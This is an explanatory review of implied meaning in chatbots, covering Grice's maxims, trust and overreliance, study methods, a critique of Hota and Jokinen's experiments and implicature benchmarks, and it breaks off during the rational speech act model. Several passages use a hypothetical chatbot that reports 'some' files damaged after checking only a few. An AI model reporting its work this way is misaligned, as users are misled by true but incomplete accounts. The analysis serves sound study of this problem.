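# Implied meaning in chatbots: user trust, user preference and the risks of seeming human

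## Implied meaning, trust and perceived humanness: definitions and measurement

People regularly convey more than their words state, and they expect listeners to infer the rest from context and the norms of conversation. Philosophers and linguists call this implied content *implicature*. Users do the same with chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language.

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) opens with an example in which a user asked GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, "Have you seen my phone?" and it answered "Yes, I have seen your phone." The answer fits the literal question, although it was untrue because a text model can't see. But people who ask this have usually lost their phone, so the question implies another one, "Where is it?" A friend who knew would say "It's in your bag."

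### Grice's account of implicature

Most later work on implied meaning builds on or argues with *Logic and Conversation*, by the philosopher Paul Grice (1975). Grice treats conversation as a joint activity whose participants share at least a loose purpose. From this he derives a *cooperative principle*, which says that participants should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at each stage. He groups more specific expectations under this principle into four categories of *conversational maxims*.

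- Quality: try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Quantity: give as much information as the current purpose requires, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly.

Grice's maxims are phrased as commands, but they describe what people ordinarily expect of each other, and he finds the same expectations outside conversation. In his example, someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Grice suspected that the second half of Quantity, which says to give no more information than is needed, might be redundant, because irrelevant detail already violates Relation. He also admitted that Relation's short wording, "be relevant", hides problems he found very hard. Relevance theorists later replaced the maxims with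 a single principle of communicative efficiency.

A listener can reason from these expectations to things the speaker never said. In Grice's best-known example, a driver stands beside a car that will not move and tells a passer-by, "I am out of petrol." The passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner", a garage here being a petrol station. The answer contains nothing about opening hours or fuel. The driver can get there anyway:

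1. The passer-by has said that there is a garage round the corner.
2. Nothing suggests that the passer-by has stopped cooperating, so the remark ought to be relevant to someone without petrol.
3. It would not be relevant if the passer-by believed the garage to be shut or empty. So the passer-by must think that it is open, or at least may be, and has petrol to sell.
4. The passer-by knows that the driver can work this out, and has done nothing to block the conclusion.
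5. So the passer-by wants the driver to draw the conclusion, or is at least willing to allow it, and has implicated that the garage is or may be open.

Hardly anyone goes through these steps consciously. Grice requires only that such an argument could replace the intuition, and later researchers have turned the reasoning into formal models. Several of the steps assume that the speaker has beliefs and aims, which makes the theory awkward to apply to a program.

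The speaker can cancel the implicature because it is not part of what the words mean. Someone can say "There is a garage round the corner, but it's closed today" without contradiction, but not "There is a garage round the corner, but there is no garage there." Context can also cancel it. If both people know that every garage in town shuts at ten and it is now midnight, the same remark no longer suggests that the driver can buy petrol tonight. In both cases, the listener drops the assumption that supported the inference, but the original sentence remains true.

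The same gap between saying and implying lets people mislead without lying. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party and she replies, "I have to work." If she does have to work but also plans to go, she has misled him without saying anything false. Similarly, every sentence in a chatbot's reply can be accurate and the reply can still leave the user with a false belief. A fact-checker who looked only at the individual sentences would miss the problem.

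Speakers often fall short of the maxims, and what a listener should conclude depends on how they do it. To *flout* a maxim is to break it so openly that the listener is bound to notice. Grice imagines a teacher writing a reference for a pupil who wants a job in philosophy. The letter praises only the pupil's English and regular attendance. The teacher obviously knows more and knows that the employer needs more, so the employer concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy and would prefer not to write it down. A speaker who breaks a maxim quietly does not imply anything in this way and is liable to mislead. Sometimes a speaker cannot satisfy one maxim without breaking another. Someone asked where a friend lives might answer "somewhere in the South of France", which gives too little information, because anything more precise would go beyond the evidence. The listener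 infers that the speaker does not know the town.

Flouting works only if the listener believes that the speaker could have followed the maxim and openly chose not to. A person who says "Yes, I have seen your phone" with a straight face might be teasing, but the same reply from GPT-3 was a poor answer. Whenever a chatbot's reply is strangely short or beside the point, users have to decide whether it is a hint or an error.

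*Scalar* implicatures depend on scales of stronger and weaker words. The standard example is "some", which suggests "not all". This observation is older than the theory. *Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes John Stuart Mill, writing in 1867, on the remark "I saw some of your children today". The parent may infer that the speaker did not see them all, because a speaker who had seen them all would most likely have said so. Under the maxim of Quantity, a speaker who is in a position to use the more informative word, "all", should use it. As with the garage, the speaker can cancel the implicature, here by saying "some of them, in fact all of them."

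Mill added that the inference holds only if the speaker knew whether the children in question were all of them, a condition that matters a good deal for chatbots. When that knowledge is in doubt, "some" may instead signal that the speaker does not know about the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Gina may well mean this if Fred asks whether all athletes smoke and she says "Some athletes smoke". If a chatbot reports that "some of the files in this folder are damaged", a user who assumes that it checked every file will conclude that the others are fine. If it opened only the first ten, its report is true but the user has no basis for that conclusion.

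### Three behaviours that studies mix

In the petrol exchange, the passer-by recognised that "I am out of petrol", on its face a report, was a request for help, and separately implied something in reply. The passer-by could also have recognised the request but implied little, by saying "the garage round the corner is open and sells petrol". Either answer could have come with or without an "Oh no, what rotten luck!"

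Chatbots can grasp what a user implies, imply things themselves, and use a *human-like tone*, meaning wording typical of an individual person, such as "I", pleasantries and expressed feelings. *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) gives "I don't know how to start this assignment" as an example of a veiled request for guidance.

A chatbot that grasps the implied request might reply, "Write the assignment question in your own words, then list what you need to find out to answer it." This reply gives advice directly, in impersonal wording. A chatbot that implies something might reply, "Many students write the introduction last." The user has to infer the advice, which is to begin somewhere other than the introduction. A chatbot with a human-like tone might reply, "Oh, I know that feeling! I'm so sorry you're stuck." This reply is warm but doesn't suggest a way to start.

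These behaviours can occur separately, but they often occur together. The remark about introductions is a sensible reply only because it also answers the user's implied request. A chatbot can also imply something without grasping what the user implied. For example, "Some students know how to start" suggests that not all do, but it helps no one. If an experimenter compares a warm, hinting, helpful chatbot with a flat, literal one and users prefer the first, the experimenter can't tell which difference they were responding to. Hota and Jokinen try to improve how well a language model grasps implied meaning with *implicature-aware prompting*, which tells the model what kind of implied intent a message carries before the model answers. Even then, the extra instructions may change the length or warmth of the replies, so a reader has to check what else differed.

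Grice's theory gives a reason to keep tone separate. He distinguishes social maxims such as "be polite", which speakers also follow, from the conversational maxims, which he ties to the particular purposes of talk. A chatbot can therefore be polite and still break the maxim of Relation in every reply.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and overtrust

*Trust* is a user's willingness to depend on a system. Much of the research starts from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people use automated machinery. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The review also quotes the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Both definitions apply only when something is at stake, so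 asking a chatbot how many tablets are safe to take requires much more trust than asking it for a limerick.

*Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Lee and See place trust and reliance at different points in a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances permit. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

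*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, distinguishes trust, which is the user's state of mind, from trustworthiness, which consists of system properties such as competence and reliability. Perceived trustworthiness is what users believe about those properties. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, divide it into ability, benevolence (whether the other party's motives match one's own) and integrity (whether that party keeps to acceptable principles). Ability applies readily to machines, but Lee and See replace the other two with the process by which the system works and the purpose its makers built it for.

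*Overtrust* is trust greater than the system's reliability warrants. Lee and See plot trust against capability, with a diagonal where the two match, overtrust above it and distrust below. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. The corresponding behaviour is over-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis define as accepting incorrect advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes over-reliance as typically unintentional and attributes it to trust or expectations that do not fit the system.

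A high trust score is good only if the chatbot deserves that trust. Suppose two chatbots each score 6 out of 7 for trust, and users act on 80 of every 100 answers from either, without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. If one chatbot is right 95% of the time and the other 60%, users act on 4 wrong answers from the first and 32 from the second. Now suppose friendlier wording leads users of the weaker chatbot to act on 90 answers instead of 80. They then act on 54 right answers instead of 48, and 36 wrong ones instead of 32. Whether that is a gain depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which no trust questionnaire measures.

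*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives the usual criterion, which is that trust in a system is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers therefore typically vary how trustworthy a system is and measure whether reliance changes with it. An experiment that changes only a chatbot's tone cannot show that trust is warranted, because the change gives users no good reason to trust the chatbot more. Implied meaning is a harder case, because a chatbot that answers the question a user meant to ask is better at part of its job, which may justify somewhat more trust. But skill at interpreting a request is no evidence that the facts in the answer are right. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, describe how users make this inference through the halo effect, in which one good quality, such as fluency or politeness, leads people to assume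 others.

### Perceived humanness and anthropomorphism

*Perceived humanness* is how far a user judges a conversation partner to be a person, or to behave like one. These two judgements can differ. A user may know that a program is answering and still find its conversation very like a person's, or may find replies mechanical despite being certain that a human support agent is typing them.

*Anthropomorphism* is the attribution of human qualities such as understanding, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Gulati and Oliver are referring to this when they write that users may believe a chatbot "knows" or "cares". People can anthropomorphize a machine without mistaking it for a person, as when they call a printer spiteful. They can also rate a chatbot's conversation as very human-like without anthropomorphizing it, because they may only be admiring a good imitation. Asking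 users only "how human did this seem?" therefore doesn't show whether they believe the chatbot understands, and that belief is more likely than an impression of humanness to affect what they do with its answers.

### What the measures can and cannot show

Most studies use rating scales, on which participants score a reply or a chatbot from, say, 1 to 7. Ratings are easy to collect and pick up differences of degree in how people judge a reply's relevance, its quality or how human it seems, but they have known weaknesses as measures of trust. Kohn and colleagues write that researchers often use their own questionnaires without validating them, and that a single score misses how trust changes during use. Many questionnaires also combine items on different things. "The chatbot is competent" measures perceived trustworthiness, while "I would follow its advice" measures an intention. *Psychophysiological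 markers of trust in automation* makes a similar criticism of scales that combine trust as an attitude with trust as an intention. If the total score rises, the reader cannot tell which part changed. Ratings also don't record what people do, and *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes a literature divided over how closely reported trust and trusting behaviour agree.

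In a forced-choice test, participants see two replies side by side and choose the better one. Hota and Jokinen added such a test because participants in their rating experiment had not seen both versions of a reply together, so the ratings could not settle which one people would pick. The method shows which reply people prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it or whether either reply is good, since participants must choose even between two bad ones. It also draws attention to differences that people may not notice in ordinary use, where they normally see one reply at a time.

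In a human-or-machine judgement, participants converse with a hidden partner, or read a transcript, and say which they think it was. This directly measures one half of perceived humanness, the belief about identity. The result has to be compared with how often judges call real people human. A chatbot judged human in 60% of conversations has done well if the figure for real people is 65%, but much less well if it is 95%. A judge who always answers "human" will be right about every person and wrong about every machine. Instructions also affect the result, because participants told to look for a machine will probably notice slips that a customer with a billing problem would ignore. The judgement doesn't measure whether users trust the chatbot's facts or would want to use it again.

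In *Wizard of Oz* studies, a person or a fixed script plays the part of the machine. The great advantage is control, because an experimenter can give every participant the same hint at the same moment in the same words, and can test behaviour that no existing system produces reliably. The experimenter learns how people respond if a chatbot behaves this way, but not how often a real chatbot would manage it or what its failures would look like. Raees and Papangelis raise this concern about simulated AI in general, which 7 of the 22 reliance studies in their review used. Each version of the method also has a drawback. A human operator really does understand the participant, so a participant who senses understanding is not mistaken about the source of the replies. A fixed script understands nothing and cannot recover if the participant says something unexpected.

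To measure overtrust in behaviour, researchers can plant wrong answers and count how many people act on them. This measure comes closest to the harm that matters, but a participant who rejects everything the chatbot says will score perfectly, so the study must include right answers too. Simple agreement rates are also flawed because they combine agreement with good advice and agreement with bad. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis review therefore ask participants to answer first, then show the advice, then let them change their answer. If someone switches from a right answer to the chatbot's wrong one, the advice plausibly caused the error. But if someone was already wrong and the chatbot agreed, the advice may have changed nothing. An older scoring method counts both cases as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues introduced a newer one in 2023, which covers only cases where the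 participant and the AI disagree and one of them is right. It measures how often people switch to correct advice and how often they keep their own correct answer when the advice is wrong.

The procedure suits some uses of a chatbot better than others, since people often ask because they have no initial answer of their own. It also doesn't show why participants follow advice. Two participants may follow the same wrong advice, one because they trust the system and the other because the task bored them. With implied meaning, the error may also lie in what a reply implies rather than in what it states. A participant who reads that "some" files are damaged and then deletes the backups has relied on the unstated claim that the rest are sound. Researchers will catch this only if they score what the reply implied as well as what it stated.

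## How users rate chatbots that respond to what they imply

Hota and Jokinen tested whether people prefer a language model's replies when the model takes account of what a message implies. They published their study in October 2025 and later revised it, changing some numbers and claiming much less. People rated these replies slightly higher and, on selected examples, chose them about two-thirds of the time. The results support chatbots that grasp implied meaning less strongly than they first appear to, mainly because the experimenters told the model what kind of thing the user wanted.

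### The three classes and the extra instruction

Hota and Jokinen sort messages by what the user wants from the reply. An *information-seeking* message calls for facts, as when a graphic designer writes that an old laptop is on its last legs and asks for durable models. A *direction-seeking* message calls for instructions, as when a new gardener whose plants keep withering asks how to start a vegetable garden in a small backyard. An *expressive* message conveys a feeling or attitude, as when a user says that seeing people support a local cause has restored their faith in humanity. The scheme draws on Grice's maxims and on the philosopher John Searle's classification of speech acts, things people do by speaking, such as asserting, requesting or thanking.

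The researchers wrote ten prompts for each class and gave them to the models under two conditions. In the baseline condition, the model received only the prompt. In the implicature-aware condition, it also received a system prompt, a block of instructions that users do not normally see. This began "You are a helpful and context-aware AI assistant" and instructed the model to interpret the user's intent in line with a stated goal. The other instructions depended on the class: the model was to supply relevant data or insights for information-seeking prompts, "provide actionable steps or directions" for direction-seeking prompts, and "acknowledge and engage with the user's personal state or sentiment" for expressive ones. The system prompt therefore specified the broad category of the message, but not what the particular user was implying.

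### What the experiments found

Experiment 1 tested whether people and models would sort the 30 prompts as intended. Annotators imagined that someone had texted them each prompt and chose the class that best described its underlying meaning. The revised version reports 51 annotators and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.414, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If the annotators used the three classes about equally often, two picked at random would have agreed on roughly 61% of prompts, compared with 33% if they had guessed.

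GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, matched the majority label on 26 of the 30 prompts. The October version reported 54 participants and an accuracy of 80% for GPT-4o, or 24 prompts, with smaller models between 40% and 60%. The difference of two prompts matters little in a test this short, since 26 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 95%. The task was also much easier than working out what somebody means. A model could correctly label "It's cold in here" as a request for action without identifying whether the speaker wants the heating turned up or a window shut.

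In Experiment 2, 84 people rated replies from five models for relevance and quality on a scale from 1 to 5. According to estimates in the revised version, an extra instruction telling the models what the user wanted raised average relevance from about 3.94 to 4.21 and average quality from 3.64 to 3.90. The gain was about 0.27 points on each measure, with 95% confidence intervals from roughly 0.1 to 0.4. The choice of model mattered much more. The best and worst models differed by 1.1 points in relevance and almost 1.6 in quality, which is four to six times the gain from the instruction.

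In the October version, Hota and Jokinen wrote that direction-seeking and expressive prompts gained the most in relevance and that smaller models gained more than large ones, but their statistics don't establish either claim. Across the three classes, the estimated gain ranges from 0.21 to 0.36 points in relevance and from 0.07 to 0.40 in quality, but chance could easily produce differences of this size (p = 0.57 for relevance and 0.11 for quality). The tests for a difference between models were also inconclusive (p = 0.28 and 0.52).

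In Experiment 3, the forced-choice test, 29 people each compared ten pairs of replies. They picked the implicature-aware reply in 196 of the 290 choices (67.6%).

### How much the study supports

Hota and Jokinen wrote each prompt to fit an intent label and always supplied that label. A deployed chatbot would have to infer the user's intent and would sometimes get it wrong, so in the revised version they describe their set-up as a "Wizard-of-Oz-style approximation" of a working system.

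Suppose that a right label raises the rating by 0.27 points on the five-point scale. By a rough calculation, if a model labels prompts as accurately as GPT-4o did, a wrong label would have to lower the rating by about 1.8 points to cancel the average gain, which seems unlikely. But if a model gets only half the labels right, as the smaller ones roughly did, a wrong label would cancel the gain by lowering the rating by just 0.27 points.

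The prompts are another weakness, because they hardly test the cases where implicature-aware prompting should matter most. The designer's message ends with "Can you suggest some laptop models" and the gardener's includes "Can you guide me". *Can you* is formally a question about ability, but hardly anyone hears it that way, so both messages state the request almost outright. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, lists ten much less direct ways to make a request, such as mentioning that the user still lacks a piece of information, or that somebody else asked about it and the user couldn't answer. The designer could have written only, "My old laptop is on its last legs, and I start a big job on Monday." With prompts like that, the label would have given the model information that the words did not, and the benefit might have been larger.

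It is also unclear whether the label produced the gain, because the baseline models had no system prompt. The added text included instructions to give actionable steps in one class and engage with feelings in another, and these instructions about format and tone could have raised ratings on their own. Hota and Jokinen's explanation of the winning replies is consistent with this, since they credit the gardening reply with a clear sequence of steps and the faith-in-humanity reply with an "empathetic and human-like voice". A useful control would have been a system prompt of similar length that requested a clear, well-organised reply but left out the user's intent. Another could have supplied the wrong label. If ratings rose just as much in either case, understanding the user would have had little to do with the gain.

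Some of the losing replies were broken. The baseline reply to the faith-in-humanity message is a note headed "Context", which describes the user in the third person and never answers. The gardening baseline rambles about hydroponics, greenhouses and self-watering containers, and repeats whole sentences. People would prefer a normal reply to these, whatever they thought about implied meaning. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and some are small, such as Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. A current chatbot is much less likely to fail like this, so the same instruction would probably improve its replies less.

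The 67.6% figure also comes from a favourable sample. After Experiment 2, Hota and Jokinen drew the ten pairs from a subset in which the two replies contrasted strongly. They warn in the revised version that the result is not an unbiased estimate of preference across all prompts. Even on these pairs, people chose the baseline reply about a third of the time.

The significance test also makes the result look more certain than it is. The October version reports a p-value of 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ from a binomial test, which treats the 290 choices as independent. But each person made ten choices, and someone who likes short replies will tend to pick them every time. A broken reply will also lose with nearly everyone who sees it. If choices about the same pair had a correlation of 0.2, for example, the 290 choices would carry about as much information as 290 / (1 + 28 × 0.2), or 44, independent ones, and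 the p-value would be around 0.02. People probably did prefer the implicature-aware replies in these ten pairs, but ten pairs are weak evidence about prompts in general.

The raters were not really users either. They read messages that somebody else had written and imagined having sent them, so nobody in the study experienced hinting at something and being understood. Hota and Jokinen also did not measure trust or reliance. One of the two laptop replies includes the false claim that the MacBook Pro has built-in Apple Pencil support. A rater could have missed the error and given the reply full marks for relevance, but it would have misled a buyer who relied on it.

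Hota and Jokinen narrowed their claims considerably between the two versions. In October they wrote that users "actively seek" communication that feels context-sensitive and human-like, and that the preference for such replies showed that care robots could "earn trust and dignity" by responding to what people imply. They also suggested that models may need new architectures to handle implicature well, which a comparison of two ways of prompting cannot test. The revised version limits the preference result to "the selected comparison set" and attributes the gains to the instruction rather than to any ability of the models to infer intent unaided. It ends with a conclusion they call modest, that implicature matters for human–computer interaction. The ratings support the more specific claim that telling a model what sort of reply a user wants can make the reply somewhat better.

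### How well current models interpret implicature

Without an experimenter to supply the label, the benefit depends on what the model can infer, and users often phrase their requests indirectly. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) classified prompts in which users wanted a chatbot to do something, and found that the share phrased indirectly rose from 34.3% in 2023 to 41.7% in 2025. The paper suggests that users have come to expect chatbots to infer what they mean. That could explain the rise, but so could a change in who uses chatbots or what they use them for.

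Early tests used simple inferences. Ruis and colleagues showed models exchanges such as "Did you leave fingerprints?" answered by "I wore gloves", and checked whether the models took the answer to mean no. Performance depended heavily on how developers had fine-tuned the model. Newer tests use more varied material and more recent models.

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, assembled 271 items, each with an implied belief and a follow-up remark that cancels or weakens it. In one, Bo offers to help and Aya replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. Bo can infer that buying the drinks would help, until Aya adds that Cai must have got round to it by now. Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, kept a question fixed and varied the situation. When a timid guest asks a host sitting beside an open window, "Don't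 you feel cold?", the question is a request to close the window, but elsewhere it might be an offer to turn on the heater. Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, gave 20 people and several models the same 36 short items, some with implied meanings and some with literal ones.

| Material | People | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" implying "not all" (Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues) | 100% | 100% (Gemma 3 27B) |
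| Causal links implied in news articles (Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues) | 90% | 94% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Constructed two-line exchanges (Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues) | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Real telephone conversations (Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues) | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Fixed questions in varied situations, hard items (Arai and Ren) | 88% | 67% (OpenAI o3) |
| Sarcasm, quantity and manner (Kang) | 92% | 86% (GPT-4o-mini) |

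Textbook cases of implied meaning are the easy ones, and even a perfect score on them can be misleading. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the conversation and asked models only whether the implied belief was true, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got every "some" item right. Statements of the form "not all places do this" are usually true, so a model can answer correctly without inferring anything from the speaker's use of "some".

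Both models and people found the items from real telephone conversations harder. Every model except Llama 3.3 70B scored below chance on them. In one example, a speaker's remark about living close to a golf course implies that the household plays there.

The gap widened when models also had to adjust their reading after the speaker took the implication back. On the telephone items, the best model got both steps right 40% of the time, compared with 72% for people. GPT-5.4 kept its reading in 96% of cases when a new remark was irrelevant, but adjusted it correctly in only 32% when the remark weakened or strengthened the implication. The method may explain part of this low score, because the researchers estimated GPT-5.4's confidence by asking each question ten times and counting the answers. If it had already answered "true" all ten times, a strengthening remark could not raise the count.

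Arai and Ren found that models often read too much into a situation. In one item, an older sibling confidently offers to carry some of a younger one's heavy shopping. People understood this as an offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had earlier ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks for the volume to be turned down. People understood this as a request for less noise, while a model interpreted it as an apology. A chatbot that makes this kind of mistake will respond to complaints nobody made, which some users may find worse than a literal reply.

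This happens less often than the 67% in the table suggests, because Arai and Ren built the hard set partly from items on which people had disagreed with the reading GPT-4o originally generated. GPT-4o scored 62% on the hard items but 82% on the full set. Newer versions of the strongest models in all these tests have also come out since, so the gap may well be smaller now.

Arai and Ren also tried to improve the models by instructing them to avoid overcommitting to an interpretation, to assume good intentions, or to consider the question, the context and the speaker's intent in order. On the full set, GPT-5-nano rose from 41% to 73% and GPT-5-mini from 71% to 81%, while larger models hardly changed. Unlike Hota and Jokinen's instructions, these explained how to interpret a message without stating the intent. The results still make it more plausible that small models benefit most from implicature-aware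 prompting, and suggest that a designer using a strong current model should expect little from it.

Chatbots can also miss what an odd phrasing implies or misjudge how strongly something is implied. Kang found that models did worst when an odd phrasing carried the meaning. For example, "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board" suggests that she didn't paint it, because otherwise the speaker would probably have said so. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate a person's ability from sentences such as "Mike can bake a cake" with "even" or "only" added. Both the people and the model inferred low ability from "even" and high ability from "only". But people's average rating for "only" was 4.31 out of 5, while the model always gave a 5. A chatbot that responded this way would treat a weak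 suggestion as a firm one.

People also differ about what a remark implies. In *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, Lombardi and Lenci criticize many studies for assuming a single correct interpretation. Hota and Jokinen's annotators often disagreed about how to classify a prompt, even with only three classes to choose from. A model that matches the majority reading will still misunderstand users who meant something else. Sometimes the model would do better to ask what the user meant, or to state the intent it inferred so that the user can correct it.

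### From interpretation to a useful reply

Even a correct interpretation may not lead to a good reply. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) found that models that were good at judging whether language suits its context were not reliably good at producing suitable language. Its tasks involved presuppositions and deductive reasoning rather than implicature, so the finding is only loosely relevant here. Still, in most of the tests above, a model picks an answer from a list rather than writing a reply to a user.

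*AURA* (2026) comes closer to the complete system that Hota and Jokinen recommend testing, because its agent itself infers the unstated need behind a query. On 100 queries designed to hide the user's need, this step raised GPT-4o-mini's average score from 0.733 to 0.804 on a scale from 0 to 1. The improvement depended heavily on including examples in the prompt. In one comparison, the step added 0.163 with examples but only 0.035 without them, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. It is unclear whether users would notice gains of this size.

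In some experiments, people talk to robots that do or don't understand indirect requests. Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018), in *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, used a waiter robot that a hidden researcher controlled. IEEE Spectrum describes an exchange in which the robot took everything literally. A participant asked, "Can I have one water?" and the robot replied that this was permissible, then asked for the order again. The participant repeated the question and got the same answer. When the participant switched to "I'll take one water", the robot thanked them for an interesting prediction.

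Unlike Hota and Jokinen's raters, the participant in that exchange had a real goal and could tell at once that the robot had not understood it. But a robot waiter that cannot take "Can I have one water?" as an order is far more literal than any current chatbot, so a large effect in such a study would not apply directly to chatbots. *Can you pass that tool?* (Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues, 2025) used the same Wizard of Oz method to study indirect requests between people and robots doing physical work together. In both robot studies, as in Hota and Jokinen's, the experimenters worked out the implied meaning.

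## Whether people hear an intention behind a chatbot's implied meaning

People find implied meanings in remarks they think an AI made, but they suspect a mistake more readily than with a human speaker. In the most direct experiment, participants read identical odd remarks attributed to either an AI companion or a person. They judged about 55% of the AI's remarks ironic, compared with 70% of the person's. The experimenters concluded that people only partly credit AI with intentions, but the results could be explained about as well by people expecting AI to make more mistakes.

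Implied meaning raises the question of intention because, on Grice's account, a listener works it out by asking what the speaker must believe. A user who concludes from "some of the files are damaged" that the rest are fine assumes that the chatbot chose "some" because it knew about the rest. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this taking the *intentional stance*, which means explaining an agent's behaviour by its beliefs, desires and intentions. People can do this without much commitment, as when a chess player says that the computer wants to trade queens. But a chatbot whose replies depend on implied meaning gives its users a reason to do it all the time.

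### Whether a chatbot can implicate anything

Connolly argues in *Conversations with Chatbots* that Grice's theory is hard to reconcile with how chatbots work. On Connolly's reading, implicature requires the audience to suppose that the speaker is cooperating and believes what is implied, and the speaker to believe that the audience can work this out, as in the garage example.

Connolly sees nothing in a chatbot's design that would justify crediting it with beliefs. A language model calculates which words are likely to come next, and the software around it arranges the output into turns of conversation. If a chatbot has no beliefs, it cannot believe that the audience will work anything out, so it cannot implicate anything.

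Connolly draws the stranger conclusion that words which would implicate something to a friend may not implicate it to a chatbot. In June 2023, a chatbot asked Connolly about a long film, and Connolly replied with delight that the credits had started rolling. The chatbot's answers treated this as a negative opinion. On this account, however, Connolly did not implicate dislike of the film, because a chatbot without beliefs can't presume or suppose anything.

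This conclusion is weaker than the one about chatbots. Grice writes that the speaker "is to be presumed" to be following the maxims, which can mean that the audience would be entitled to presume it. His requirement on the speaker concerns only what the speaker thinks the audience can work out. On that reading, a user who expects the chatbot to catch a hint has implicated something whether or not the chatbot believes anything, just as a letter can contain a hint even if nobody reads it.

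The problem remains under other theories of implied meaning. Connolly notes that relevance theory also explains communication by what speakers intend. Even Lepore and Stone, who attribute implied meaning to convention much more than Grice did, hold that the speaker's intentions determine which convention applies.

One reply is that chatbots have something that functions as belief. Connolly cites Reuben Cohn-Gordon, who suggests that people underrate next-word prediction because they picture the autocomplete on a phone. Connolly also cites a simulated town whose inhabitants, run by language models, passed on information, arranged to meet and organised events together.

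A more basic reason to doubt Connolly's premise is that a description of neurons firing doesn't mention beliefs either, so the absence of beliefs from a description of a chatbot's machinery proves little. Connolly concedes in a footnote that the premise may beg the question against theories on which the mind is a kind of computation. Still, implicature needs beliefs about what the listener will conclude, and a chatbot might keep track of which files are damaged without keeping track of what the user will infer from the word "some".

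Other philosophers deny that the chatbot is really conversing. Noam Chomsky and two co-authors called ChatGPT "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" in 2023, and Connolly takes them to mean that its output has no linguistic meaning. Connolly objects with the case of a novelist who alternates between writing chapters and having a program draft them from a plot summary. If the program's sentences meant nothing, readers would keep passing from meaningful chapters to meaningless ones without noticing.

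Fintan Mallory offers a milder version, in which users knowingly pretend that a chatbot's sentences mean something and respond accordingly. This explains how people can follow a chatbot's hints while denying that it has a mind, but not why they should believe what they infer. A user who deletes the backups because the chatbot said that only "some" files are damaged actually believes that other files are intact.

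Mitchell Green and Jan Michel lower the requirements instead. They borrow the philosopher David Armstrong's distinction between intending to do something, which requires believing you can do it, and having it as an objective, which doesn't. A machine with objectives but no beliefs might then be able to perform some speech acts. But Green and Michel's definition of objectives leaves out the speaker's thoughts about what the audience is thinking. Implicature depends on those thoughts, so, as Connolly says, the proposal does not yet cover it.

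Users can often decide whether to rely on an inference without settling whether the chatbot intended it. Grice distinguished the way words mean things from the way spots mean measles, which involves no intention. Suppose a chatbot writes that "some" files are damaged only after checking every file and finding undamaged ones. The word is then good evidence that not all are damaged, whatever the chatbot believes, if anything. If it writes "some" as soon as it finds one damaged file, the word is poor evidence, as it would be from a human assistant with the same habit.

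### How the inference depends on the speaker

The *rational speech act model*, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns Grice's reasoning into arithmetic. It has three parts, where *u* is what the speaker says and *m* is a possible meaning:

- A literal listener rules out only the meanings that would make the words false: L₀(m | u) ∝ truth(u, m) × P(m). Here truth is 1 or 0, and P(m) is how likely the meaning was beforehand.
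- A speaker favours words that would lead the literal listener to the right meaning, minus any cost of saying them: S(u | m) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(m | u) − cost(u)]).
- A pragmatic listener works back from the speaker's choice: L(m | u) ∝ S(u | m) × P(m).

The speaker's rationality, α, means only how strongly the speaker prefers the most informative words. At α = 0, the speaker picks a true statement at random. When α is large, the speaker almost always picks the most informative one.

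Suppose that either all the files in the folder are damaged or only some are, that the two cases are equally likely, and that the chatbot can say "some" as easily as "all". "Some" is true in both cases, so a literal listener who hears it gives each a probability of one half. A literal listener who hears "all" concludes that every file is damaged.

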